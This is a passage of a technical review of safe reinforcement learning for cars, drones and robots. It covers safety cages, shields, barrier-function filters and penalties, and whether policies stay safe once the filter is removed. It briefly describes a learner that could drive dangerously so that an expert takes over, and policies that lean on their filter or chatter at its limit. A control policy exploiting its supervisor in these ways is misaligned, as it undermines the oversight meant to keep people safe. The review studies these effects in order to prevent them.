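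A penalty can also work without any override. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) used barrier functions only to calculate the reward. In its simulation, several connected vehicles cross a four-way intersection, each following its own route. The vehicles are small models with a wheelbase of 16 centimetres and a top speed of 1 m/s. At every step, the algorithm checks whether the vehicles' joint actions satisfy the barrier condition. If they don't, it applies a penalty that grows with the size of the breach, up to a maximum. The penalty affects what the vehicles learn but doesn't stop them from carrying out the unsafe action.

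Xu and Alrifaee compared it with two simpler penalties, one for being too close to another vehicle and one for a short time to collision. They trained all three with multi-agent PPO and varied the settings of each. The score for a one-minute test was the number of successful crossings minus the number of collisions, with a deduction for rough driving:

| Penalty based on | Average score over all settings | Best score | Correction a filter would still need, best policy |
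|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier function did well with every setting, whereas most of the value of the time-to-collision penalty depended on tuning. After tuning, the penalty came within 10% of the best score. It performed best with a threshold of six seconds, the longest tested, so an even longer one might have narrowed the gap. A simple quantity such as time to collision can therefore teach a policy almost as well as a formula derived from a vehicle model, but the designer of a safety cage may have to train many policies to find the right threshold.

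The experiment also shows that a policy trained with a penalty but no cage, the version missing from the Surrey study, can learn to drive well on its own. But it had no version with the filter switched on during training, so it doesn't show what an override would have added. The number of training runs per setting is also unclear. If there was only one, the best scores are partly luck, and the time-to-collision penalty had more chances at a high score because it was tried at more settings.

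### Symbolic rules, penalties and constrained learning

Written rules can also use words like "close" instead of measurements. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote rules such as "if a car is close and directly above, do not move up" for a road-crossing game and four Atari games. The agent learned with DQN, an off-policy algorithm that chooses from a short list of actions. When its chosen action broke a rule, the program executed a random safe action instead and stored that action in the replay memory.

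The rules reduced deaths during training in all five games but did not eliminate them, because they applied only one step ahead. The agents also learned faster and reached higher scores. In one version, the rules checked only the random exploratory actions, not the policy's own choices. The agent still mastered the road-crossing game, which plain DQN failed to learn in 25,000 episodes. Giving DQN a negative reward for collisions did not help in that game.

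This is some of the best evidence that rules can improve a policy and not just correct it. But the games have no braking distances or friction, and Nikonova and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each agent.

A later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), addresses both the short horizon and the number of runs. It used LogiCity, a simulated city made of grid squares, where the agent moves one square at a time and earns one point for reaching its goal. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route. Under the simple safety rules, it is unsafe to move into a square with a pedestrian or, on the larger of the two maps, into a military zone.

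These rules judge a single step. To look further ahead, the researchers let the agent choose among *options*, sequences of steps to which it commits as a whole. Each option here means driving to the next intersection in one of four directions. The safety of an option *o* is the probability that all of its steps are safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

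An option with three steps that are each 90% safe is therefore 73% safe. The agent has no model of the consequences of its actions, so a separate network, the *safety critic*, learns these probabilities from experience. Like the critic in an actor-critic algorithm, it updates its estimate after each step by combining the safety of that step with its estimate for the rest of the option.

The shield then multiplies the probability the policy gives each option by the option's safety. If the policy gives two options equal probability and they are 90% and 10% safe, the agent takes the safer one nine times out of ten. Unlike a safety cage, this shield makes dangerous choices less likely but still allows them.

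Ascari and colleagues trained every method ten times with PPO. They compared their shield with a one-step shield, a plain penalty and *constrained reinforcement learning*. The constrained method sets a limit on safety violations and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight, increasing it while the policy exceeds the limit.

On the larger map, an agent that chose single steps never learned to reach the goal, with or without the one-step shield. Agents that chose whole options did learn to reach it, even without a shield. Adding a shield to the options led to 87% fewer violations than unshielded options and 83% fewer than constrained learning, even though the safety critic was learning at the same time. Training the critic in advance brought violations close to zero, but this requires an extra phase of data collection.

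The researchers tried six values of the plain penalty between 0.1 and 1.0 on this map, and the agent stopped reaching the goal with each of them. Constrained learning had a similar tradeoff between reaching the goal and avoiding violations. In preliminary runs with the limit set to zero, adjusting the penalty slowly gave a policy that solved the task but caused 817 violations in training. Adjusting it 15 times as fast reduced the violations to 206, but the policy no longer reached the goal.

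On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its previous action instead of taking the one it has just chosen, which acts as a form of inertia. The one-step rule lets an agent heading for a pedestrian wait until the last square to turn, but the agent may then carry straight on. A safety cage that brakes too late has the same problem. All the methods learned the task, including the plain penalty. The option shield led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, 79% fewer than the penalty and 80% fewer than constrained learning, again with the critic learning during the run.

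The final policies on the smaller map earned about the same reward, so the shield's advantage was again safer training. LogiCity does not model speed, distance or braking, and the researchers name CARLA as a natural next step.

### When an expert takes over

A human or a trained driving policy can do the job of the cage. In a 2017 study by Saunders and colleagues, a person overrode the agent's dangerous actions, and the system learned from these decisions when to intervene. In expert-guided policy optimization, which Peng, Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, a trained driving policy takes over when the learner's behaviour becomes risky and shows the learner how to continue.

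The method also limits how often the learner may need help, because the learner could otherwise learn to drive dangerously so that the expert takes over. A policy trained with a safety cage could come to rely on the cage in the same way, and the penalty for corrections discourages this. A later method, human-AI copilot optimization, replaces the expert with a person.

An expert teaches a policy better than a written rule does. The Surrey cage specifies braking of at least 40%, whereas an expert demonstrates the whole manoeuvre, including how to return to a comfortable distance. An expert can also react to hazards the rule writers didn't anticipate, such as a mattress on the road, where a cage that only measures the gap to the car ahead gives no guidance.

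Written rules are much easier to apply than supervision by a person or a trained expert policy. Nikonova and colleagues call constant human oversight time-consuming and often unrealistic. The Surrey policy trained for up to 417 hours of simulated driving, and supervising a run of that length in real time would take a person more than ten working weeks. An expert policy avoids the need for constant human oversight, but it has to be trained first, possibly through the crashes the method is supposed to avoid. It is also usually a neural network, so engineers can't look up why it took over, as they can with the threshold in a safety cage.

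The two approaches can be combined. In Hu and colleagues' active-learning system, for example, the expert can be either a human or a set of rules. None of the experiments above compares an expert with written rules on the same task, so it is unclear how much faster a policy would learn from the better of the two.

### Which claims hold up?

The studies differ as much in the number of training runs as in their rules:

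| Study | Source of the check | Task and algorithm | Main comparison | Runs per version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Barrier function | Car following; TRPO, DDPG | No filter | Several | No collisions in training; faster learning with TRPO only |
| Krasowski and colleagues (2020) | All reachable positions | Lane changes; PPO | Collision penalty | One per network type | No collisions in training; fewer steps; worse with layer off |
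| Wang | Barrier functions | Highway driving; PPO | Collision penalty | One | No collisions in training; with correction penalty, about equal with layer off |
| *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* | Shield from simulation | Cruise control and other tasks | Penalty; shield added later | 10 | Better with shield from the start |
| *It's Time to Play Safe* | Shield from a timed model | Platoons | Shield added later | 20 | Worse with shield from the start |
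| Aksjonov and Kyrki | Hand-written brake rule | Left turn; PPO | Brake without penalty | One | Penalty reduced reliance on the brake |
| Xu and Alrifaee | Barrier function as reward | Intersection; multi-agent PPO | Simpler penalties | Unclear | Best score, narrowly; much less tuning |
| Nikonova and colleagues | Hand-written symbolic rules | Games; DQN | No rules; collision penalty | Not reported | Fewer deaths, faster learning, higher scores |
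| Ascari and colleagues | Logic rules and safety critic | Grid city; PPO | Penalty; constrained learning | 10 | Far fewer violations, similar reward |

The best-replicated claim is that safety rules reduce collisions during training. The reduction appears with different algorithms, tasks and kinds of rules, and the LogiCity study confirms it over ten runs in comparisons with both a penalty and constrained learning. It is also the least surprising result, since overrides are meant to prevent collisions. The size of the reduction depends on how far ahead the rules check. Checks that accounted for braking distances or reachable positions prevented every collision, while some collisions still occurred with one-step rules.

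Several groups report faster learning, but the evidence is less clear-cut. Cheng and colleagues changed more than the filter, so the filter alone may not explain their result. The lane-changing policies needed fewer training steps but far more computing time. In the 2020 platoon study, the learners earned less reward with the shield on.

Of the claimed benefits, a better final policy is supported by the fewest runs. Outside Surrey, only four highway policies trained with a safety layer were tested with it off, and each was trained only once. Three crashed far more often than their counterparts trained without the layer, and the fourth, which had a correction penalty, did about as well as its counterpart. Results from the road-crossing game do support the claim, but for cars the evidence of a safer policy still comes mainly from one pair of small networks in Surrey.

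## Does the policy stay safe when the cage is removed?

A policy trained with a safety cage has learned to drive a car that sometimes brakes by itself. Once the cage is switched off, the policy may brake at a headway of 1.2 seconds because it has learned the cage's rules, or it may still accelerate there because it has come to rely on the cage to brake.

To tell the two apart, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran each trained policy with and without its supervisor in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They call a policy dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly without the supervisor.

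### A drone that could not fly without its filter

The most detailed evidence of dependence comes from a drone. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. A flight has 250 steps, and each step earns

$$r = e^{-2d^2}$$

where *d* is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should have reached. A perfect flight therefore earns 250. The drone also had to respect limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the position limit.

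A *model predictive safety filter* enforced these limits. The Surrey cage reacts to the current headway and time to collision, whereas this filter plans ahead. At each time step:

1. The policy proposes a thrust for each of the four rotors.
2. The filter uses a model of the drone to search for a sequence of 20 commands, covering 0.4 seconds, that starts as close as possible to the proposal. The sequence must keep the drone within its limits even if the model is wrong by up to a known amount.
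3. The sequence must also end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.
4. The drone carries out only the first command, and the search starts again.

Once the filter finds a safe sequence, it can always fall back on the rest of that sequence and then on the backup controller. A similar filter for a car would approve a pedal command only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. In practice, the researchers softened the limits so that the search always had a solution, which allowed a few small violations.

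They trained five agents per version with PPO. The protected agents had the filter, started every episode in a state the filter could keep safe, and lost reward in proportion to the squared correction. The unprotected agents had no filter, and some of them paid a fixed penalty for each step that broke a limit. The researchers then tested all agents from 100 starting points:

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with violations |
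|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Unprotected, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Protected, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Protected, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Protected, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Protected, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The protected agents broke far fewer limits in training and also learned in fewer steps. Compared with unprotected agents trained without a penalty, they reached 80% of their final return in about a tenth of the steps and passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute. In computing time, they reached 80% of their final return about twice as fast but took about twice as long to pass a return of 200.

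Without the filter, the agents with the two smallest correction penalties could hardly fly the path. A return of 11.2 corresponds to staying about 1.2 metres from the target throughout the flight. At a penalty weight of 10, the average return did not change, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. No flight can earn more than 250, so some of those flights must have gone badly.

The weight matters because squaring makes the penalty for a small correction very small. A correction of 0.1, in the units of the drone's commands, reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 at a weight of 1 and by 0.1 at a weight of 10, out of a possible 1 per step.

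Every version of the policy broke limits with the filter off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty. They also flew a real Crazyflie drone, but with the filter on, so those flights don't show how the policies would perform without it.

### How much does a penalty help?

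Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effect of the filter from that of the penalty. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter used a barrier function, and the penalty applied whenever a proposed movement broke the barrier condition. They trained the policies with PPO and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

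| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. Almost all of the lasting benefit came from the penalty. Training with both raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points over the penalty alone, or eight layouts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the difference grew to 4.1 points.

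The Surrey study did not include a penalty-only policy. If this result carries over to cars, most of the final safety could come from the penalty alone, and the filter would mainly prevent crashes during training.

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with both parts and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its velocity command led into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. A policy trained with neither part stumbled on those steps, but this comparison can't show which part was responsible for the improvement.

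Dependence also varies between training runs. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per version, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and found that agents sometimes become dependent on the supervisor. In a two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents trained with one type of supervisor succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without it. When training included a small penalty for interventions, the success rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the agents trained with the penalty did equally well with and without the supervisor.

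The random seed partly determined whether an agent became dependent on the cage, so a single training run, like those at Surrey, can't show that a method avoids dependence.

The type of supervisor mattered too. The best results came from one that compared the spacecraft's next state with a predefined set of safe states and switched to a backup controller only at the last moment. Agents trained with this supervisor and the penalty docked in 88% of two-dimensional attempts with the supervisor active and 89% without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late intervention leaves the agent more room to explore. The Surrey cage also intervenes fairly late, but it then makes the smallest permitted correction, an approach that generally worked less well in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments.

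When tested without a supervisor, the agents that succeeded most consistently were those trained with no supervisor and a penalty for actual violations. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for a two-player version of Snake. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield outperformed every agent trained with one, even those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action. The paper suggests that those agents were penalized for moves that could eventually lead to a collision, whereas the unshielded agent was penalized for the move that actually caused it.

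### When the reward and the rules agree

The highway policies did much better than the drone's. Both Surrey networks trained with the cage and penalty avoided collisions when the cage was off, although the penalty was small.

A likely reason is that their reward already encouraged safe driving. A policy that keeps to the two-second target stays out of the cage's range and has little need for it in ordinary traffic. The drone's reward conflicted with its limits, because part of the path lay outside the permitted space. The best unprotected agents earned an average of 229.0 without a filter, compared with 214.1 for the best protected agents with one. Respecting the limits therefore reduced the return by about 7%.

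This explanation is inferred from two very different experiments and is probably incomplete. To stay within the position limits, the drone had to miss the outermost points of its path by at most about 12 centimetres, which would reduce the reward there by less than 3%. A conflict of this size could explain why a policy keeps choosing actions that the filter has to correct, but it hardly explains why the drone loses its path altogether. A quadrotor also needs constant balancing, while a car remains stable even if it gets slightly too close to the next one.

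The docking task is another reason for caution, because some agents came to depend on the supervisor even though the reward and the supervisor's speed limit both favoured a slow arrival. A spacecraft that arrives faster than 0.2 m/s counts as crashed and loses a point. With the supervisor on, these agents may rarely have experienced the crashes that would have taught them to slow down.

To test whether conflict between the reward and the cage makes policies depend on the cage, the highway policies could be retrained with a target headway of 1.2 seconds, leaving the cage, penalty and traffic unchanged. The reward would then be highest at a headway where the cage's headway rule requires 40% braking. Because following at 1.2 seconds is riskier in itself, each policy would need to be compared with one trained for the same target without a cage. If conflict causes dependence, training with the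 cage should make policies with the 1.2-second target more likely to crash once the cage is removed, but not policies with the two-second target. Each version would need perhaps ten training runs, because dependence varies with the random seed.

The drone experiment could be reversed in the same way, by shrinking the figure-eight until it fits inside all the limits. If the drone still failed to follow the path without the filter, the conflict between the path and the limits could not be the main cause.

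### Withdrawing the supervisor gradually

A policy might adapt better if the supervisor is removed gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared sudden and gradual removal of a shield on simulated tasks in which the agent observes only part of its surroundings. Agents whose shield was switched off suddenly had relied on it too much. When the researchers instead applied the shield with a probability that shrank over time, the agents remained safe after it was gone.

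As the probability that the shield is active falls, the policy starts to experience the consequences of its own proposals. If the shield is active at only one step in ten, nine out of ten dangerous proposals are carried out. In a real car, this would bring back some of the danger that the cage is meant to prevent, so the policy should already be fairly safe before the withdrawal begins. Carr and colleagues recommend the method mainly for shields that are stricter than necessary.

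In a study of highway lane changes, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tied the withdrawal to how well the learner was doing. Their supervisor, or teacher, was not a set of written rules but a policy they had already trained in a simpler environment. A safety cost measured how close the car was to others:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{TH}{1.2}\right)$$

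The cost is 0 at a headway of 1.2 seconds or more and 0.25 at 0.9 seconds. When the cost exceeded a threshold τ, the teacher drove for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the algorithm updated the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

where r̂ is the recent share of steps driven by the teacher and r* is a reference share, with τ kept between zero and a maximum. The best reference share they tried was 5%. If the teacher has recently driven only 1% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.02. After five such updates, a threshold of 0.25 would become 0.35, and the teacher would take over at a headway of 0.78 seconds instead of 0.9. If the learner gets worse and needs the teacher more than 5% of the time, the threshold falls again.

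Huang and colleagues then tested the teacher and the learner separately in medium traffic:

| Policy | Crashes | Average safety cost | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1% | 0.25 | 18.8 m/s |
| Learner before training | 75% | 1.96 | 20.3 m/s |
| Learner after training | 1% | 0.11 | 21.8 m/s |

The trained learner crashed as rarely as its teacher, kept safer distances and drove faster. It crashed in 1%, 1% and 2% of episodes in light, medium and dense traffic. With a fixed intervention setting instead of the adaptive threshold, the rates were 7%, 6% and 9%. A constrained learner without a teacher had similar rates of 6%, 8% and 9%. The teacher therefore reduced crashes in the finished policy only when its involvement adapted to the learner.

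The learner also had a collision penalty and a limit on its safety cost, so some of its skill came from those. In recorded traffic from a US highway, it crashed in 9% of episodes, which was less often than the other methods but far more often than in simulated traffic.

A designer could adapt this method to a safety cage by lowering the 1.6-second headway threshold when interventions become rare and raising it when they increase. The cage would then stop intervening in mild situations before dangerous ones, whereas a shield that fades at random is equally likely to stop intervening in either.

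A policy that rarely needs correction may still be unsafe without the cage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and much less later in training. The policy had learned to propose safer paths in the states it reached with the filter on. Without the filter, a small error could take the car into a state it had never reached in training.

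### Training on dangers the filter prevented

Those missing states can be added artificially. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots to cross a shared space while a central filter prevented collisions. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a team trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes without the filter.

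The researchers identified two causes. The first was action aliasing, which led the critic to overrate unsafe proposals that the filter had corrected. When they replaced SAC with a method that learns only from executed actions, collisions fell to 8.0%. The second cause was that the replay memory contained hardly any near-collisions. With 16 robots in the space, both methods led to a collision in every episode.

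They therefore generated artificial states in which a robot was close to an obstacle or another robot and moving toward it, so no robot had to get into danger. The filter calculated a safe action for each state, and they trained the policy to copy that action. With this added training, the three-robot team had no collisions in 300 episodes without the filter, and the collision rate with 16 robots fell to 7%. Across all six settings in which the robots sensed only their immediate surroundings, they had no collisions in 1,800 episodes.

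By contrast, with a filter and penalty combined as in *CBF-RL*, collisions occurred in 44% of episodes in the hardest setting with local sensing, compared with 2.7% for a single robot. A penalty that works for one robot may therefore not be enough in a crowded space.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from imperfect copying. Suppose the barrier condition lets the safety margin *h* shrink at a rate of at most α*h*, and the policy exceeds this rate by at most ν. For robots that control their speed directly and start in a safe state, the margin then never falls below

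$$h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

With α = 2 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 m/s, a robot could cross its safety margin by no more than 5 centimetres, however long it drives. The guarantee is weaker for robots that control their acceleration, as a car does, and the researchers relied on tests for these.

This method would be particularly easy to use with a safety cage. A program could generate thousands of emergencies and calculate the minimum braking for each, whereas the Surrey retraining of 2019 used only situations the car had reached. The training should penalise the policy only for braking less than the minimum.

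### Keeping the filter on

A policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter stays in the finished system. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots keep the same filter in training and in use so that their policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports this approach with a proof that, under its assumptions, a policy that learns behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the policy alone.

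A correction penalty can still be worthwhile in such a system, in case the filter fails. For the drone, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the average return by less than 2% with the filter on, but increased it from 31.2 to 210.7 with the filter off.

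## When do the rules fail or hold the policy back?

A car that keeps its safety cage after training still depends on good rules. The rules can fail when measurements are wrong or when braking does more harm than good. Even rules that work as written can make the policy worse by keeping it away from states it needs to learn about.

### Wrong measurements

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s on an empty highway when its radar misclassifies a bridge as a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead. The calculated time to collision (TTC) is one second, so the cage brakes fully even though nothing is in the way.

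Production cars with automatic braking have also braked when they didn't need to. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars after about 25,900 reports, none of which involved a crash. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. Drivers report only some events, so these figures don't give a rate of false braking, but they suggest that better software can prevent much of it.

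The sensors can also make the opposite error and miss a vehicle. If they fail to detect a slow car in fog, both rules set the minimum braking to 0 and the policy may accelerate. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility. The case file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Full Self-Driving is not a safety cage, but a cage that relied on the same cameras would probably have missed the same hazards.

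A second sensor helps, but the designer must decide what the cage does when the two disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If either sensor can trigger braking, misses fall to 0.01% but false alarms rise to about 2%. Requiring both to agree reverses this, with false alarms at 0.01% and misses at about 2%. These figures assume the sensors' errors are independent, but fog that obscures one camera's view usually obscures the other's.

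Measurements can also arrive late. In the earlier example with a gap of 27 metres and a closing speed of 21 m/s, the TTC is 1.29 seconds and the cage requires 71% braking. If the data are 0.3 seconds old, the recorded gap is 33.3 metres, the calculated TTC is 1.59 seconds and the cage requires only 46%. This error is easier to correct because, at constant speeds, the calculated TTC is too long by exactly the delay. A designer who knows the delay can subtract it.

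### When braking is the wrong response

A car pulls in 15 metres ahead of a car with a safety cage, both travelling at 30 m/s. The headway is half a second, so the cage brakes fully. On a dry road, if the policy adds no braking, the caged car loses about 8 m/s in the first second. A truck is following 15 metres behind it, and the truck's driver needs a second to react. By then the truck is only about 10 metres away and closing at 8 m/s. Even if it then brakes at 6 m/s², it will use up almost all of the original 15 metres. Had the cage braked at 2 m/s², the gap in front would have opened more slowly, but the gap to the truck would have shrunk by only one metre in that first second.

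Collisions of this kind seem to be rare after false braking. Reuters reports that in the Tesla case, the regulator found that the braking did not shorten the distance to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision. However, NHTSA (2025) found three alleged crashes among 475 reports of unexpected emergency braking in about 295,000 Honda cars. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal. All these cars had a human driver who could respond, but the Surrey policy cannot reduce the cage's minimum braking.

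The Surrey experiments could not reveal this danger because Kuutti and colleagues simulated only two vehicles on a straight road, with none behind the learner. A designer could add a rule that limits braking when a follower is close, but that rule may conflict with the rules for the car in front.

Sometimes a car can avoid a collision only by steering, which the cage cannot do. On the slippery road from the earlier calculation, a car doing 30 m/s needs 115 metres to stop, so it cannot brake in time to avoid a stationary car 70 metres ahead. Moving 3.5 metres sideways into a free lane takes about 2.2 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², or 65 metres of road, so a swerve could narrowly avoid the collision. The cage may make that swerve harder, because it requires harder braking as the gap shrinks, and braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering.

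### Situations the rules leave out

Neither rule has an input for pedestrians. If a pedestrian in town steps onto the road 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s, with no vehicle ahead, the cage does nothing, even though full braking on a dry road would stop the car in 10 metres. The cage also does not respond to a car crossing at a junction until that car is in the learner's lane.

The rules cover only part of a cut-in. The other driver may take several seconds to change lanes, but the headway changes only when the cage starts to treat that car as the one ahead. In the example with the truck, the minimum braking jumps from 0 to 100% within one 40-millisecond step. A rule that treated a car as the one ahead as soon as it moved towards the lane would spread the braking over more time, but it would also react to drivers who wander within their own lane.

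The policy has no experience of these situations either, because the Surrey training traffic didn't contain them. It can't learn to handle them from a correction penalty, which applies only where a rule exists.

Engineers usually respond by restricting where the car may drive. They define an *operational design domain*, a list of conditions in which the system should never have certain kinds of failure. For the two-rule cage, this might be following another vehicle in a single highway lane, without pedestrians or junctions. But people sometimes walk along a highway after a breakdown, so the car also needs a way to detect that it has left its domain.

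### Rules that contradict each other

Kuutti and colleagues' two rules can never conflict, because braking harder satisfies both. A rule about the vehicle behind could conflict with them. Suppose the headway rule requires at least 40% braking, while the new rule allows at most 20% because a truck is 10 metres behind. Each rule is sensible, but no amount of braking satisfies both.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to find such conflicts before the vehicle drives. They write all the requirements as one logical formula φ and check whether it is *realizable*:

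$$\forall\, o, h \;\; \exists\, a : \;\; \varphi(a, o, h)$$

For every observation *o* and every safe history *h*, there must be an action *a* that meets all the requirements. The two conflicting rules would fail this check, so the designer would have to change them, for example by giving the front rule priority.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to a simulated robot that uses a laser scanner to find its way around unknown obstacles. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of attempts and collided in 1.2%. The check guaranteed that the shield could always offer a safe action, but it requires a model of the robot's motion. The number and complexity of the requirements can also grow exponentially, which makes the check harder to compute.

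Rules can be realizable, meaning that they always leave a permitted action, and still fail to prevent an accident. To explain their notation, Kim and colleagues use a robot on a line that must not go below position zero. Their deliberately simple rule forbids moving back by more than 1 when the position is below 1. The robot can always comply, for example by standing still, but from position 0.5 the rule also permits a step of −0.8, which takes the robot to −0.3. Proving that rules are realizable therefore doesn't establish that they prevent accidents, which must be shown separately.

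A shield needs a fallback for states in which no action is permitted. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls such states "dangerous" and has the shield allow the action with the lowest calculated risk. For the car in front of the truck, the shield would compare the risk of a front collision with that of a rear one. A cage made only of thresholds can't make this comparison because it doesn't calculate the risks.

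### What caution costs the learner

Strict rules can prevent a policy from learning the intended behavior. If the headway threshold were 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6, the cage would brake whenever the car approached its two-second target. The policy would rarely experience the headway that earns the most reward, and would probably learn to follow from farther back.

A recent experiment with small simulated worlds shows how steep this trade-off can be. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied how many steps ahead a shield looks for danger. In one world, the agent earns points at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. These are averages over 100 training runs:

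| Steps the shield looks ahead | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the agent scored 30.4 but fell into the well in 99.2% of episodes. In another world, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it could slip at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it chose the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it chose the safe road, and its reward fell by almost half. The lookahead affected safety much less in the other three worlds.

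A cautious shield can also keep the agent from finding better routes. This shield learns the odds of each outcome from the agent's experience, so it can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explored. In two of the worlds, agents that explored only within the shield missed more promising routes. In a simulated aircraft task, caution sometimes even made the final policy less safe, because the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route when an untried one might have been safer.

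Exploring outside the shield carries little risk in a simulator. At the Surrey cage's 25 steps per second, leaving 5% of commands unprotected would mean more than one every second. A single 40-millisecond command hardly changes a car's motion, but on a real road the designer would still have to limit how many unprotected commands could occur in a row.

The policy may also learn to drive at the rule's limit. If a car earns more reward for following closely, it can keep accelerating and let the cage brake each time the headway reaches 1.6 seconds. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier studies of this "chattering", in which a policy that doesn't account for its filter repeatedly triggers the filter. The highway reward depends only on the headway and how it changes, so it doesn't directly penalize the jerky ride.

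### The best policy behind a perfect filter

These costs raise the question of whether a filter always limits what a policy can achieve. The 2025 paper proves that a *perfect* filter does not. It starts from the largest controlled-invariant set and counts an action as safe if the next state is certain to be in this set. With A_safe(s) for the safe actions in state *s*, the filter φ must satisfy two conditions:

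$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition is that the filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, and the second is that it changes nothing else. The theorem also assumes that training starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the laws of motion changes over time.

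Under these assumptions, the paper proves that training never leaves the safe set, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses. It also proves that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind still converges with the filter on. Finally, it proves that a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with the filter on is also within ε of the best policy that never breaks the safety requirement, provided the filter stays on.

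The proof of the third result compares two ways of choosing the best action. Behind the filter, the learner may propose anything, but the vehicle executes only safe actions. Because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged, the learner can still obtain every one of them. The best value over all proposals is therefore the best value over the safe actions:

$$\sup_{a}\,\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] \;=\; \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]$$

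On each side, *s′* is the state that follows the executed action. This equation holds in every safe state, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

The theorem describes the best policy that exists, but a given algorithm may not find it. Deep algorithms such as DDPG have no general proof of convergence, and action aliasing can leave them stuck on a worse policy.

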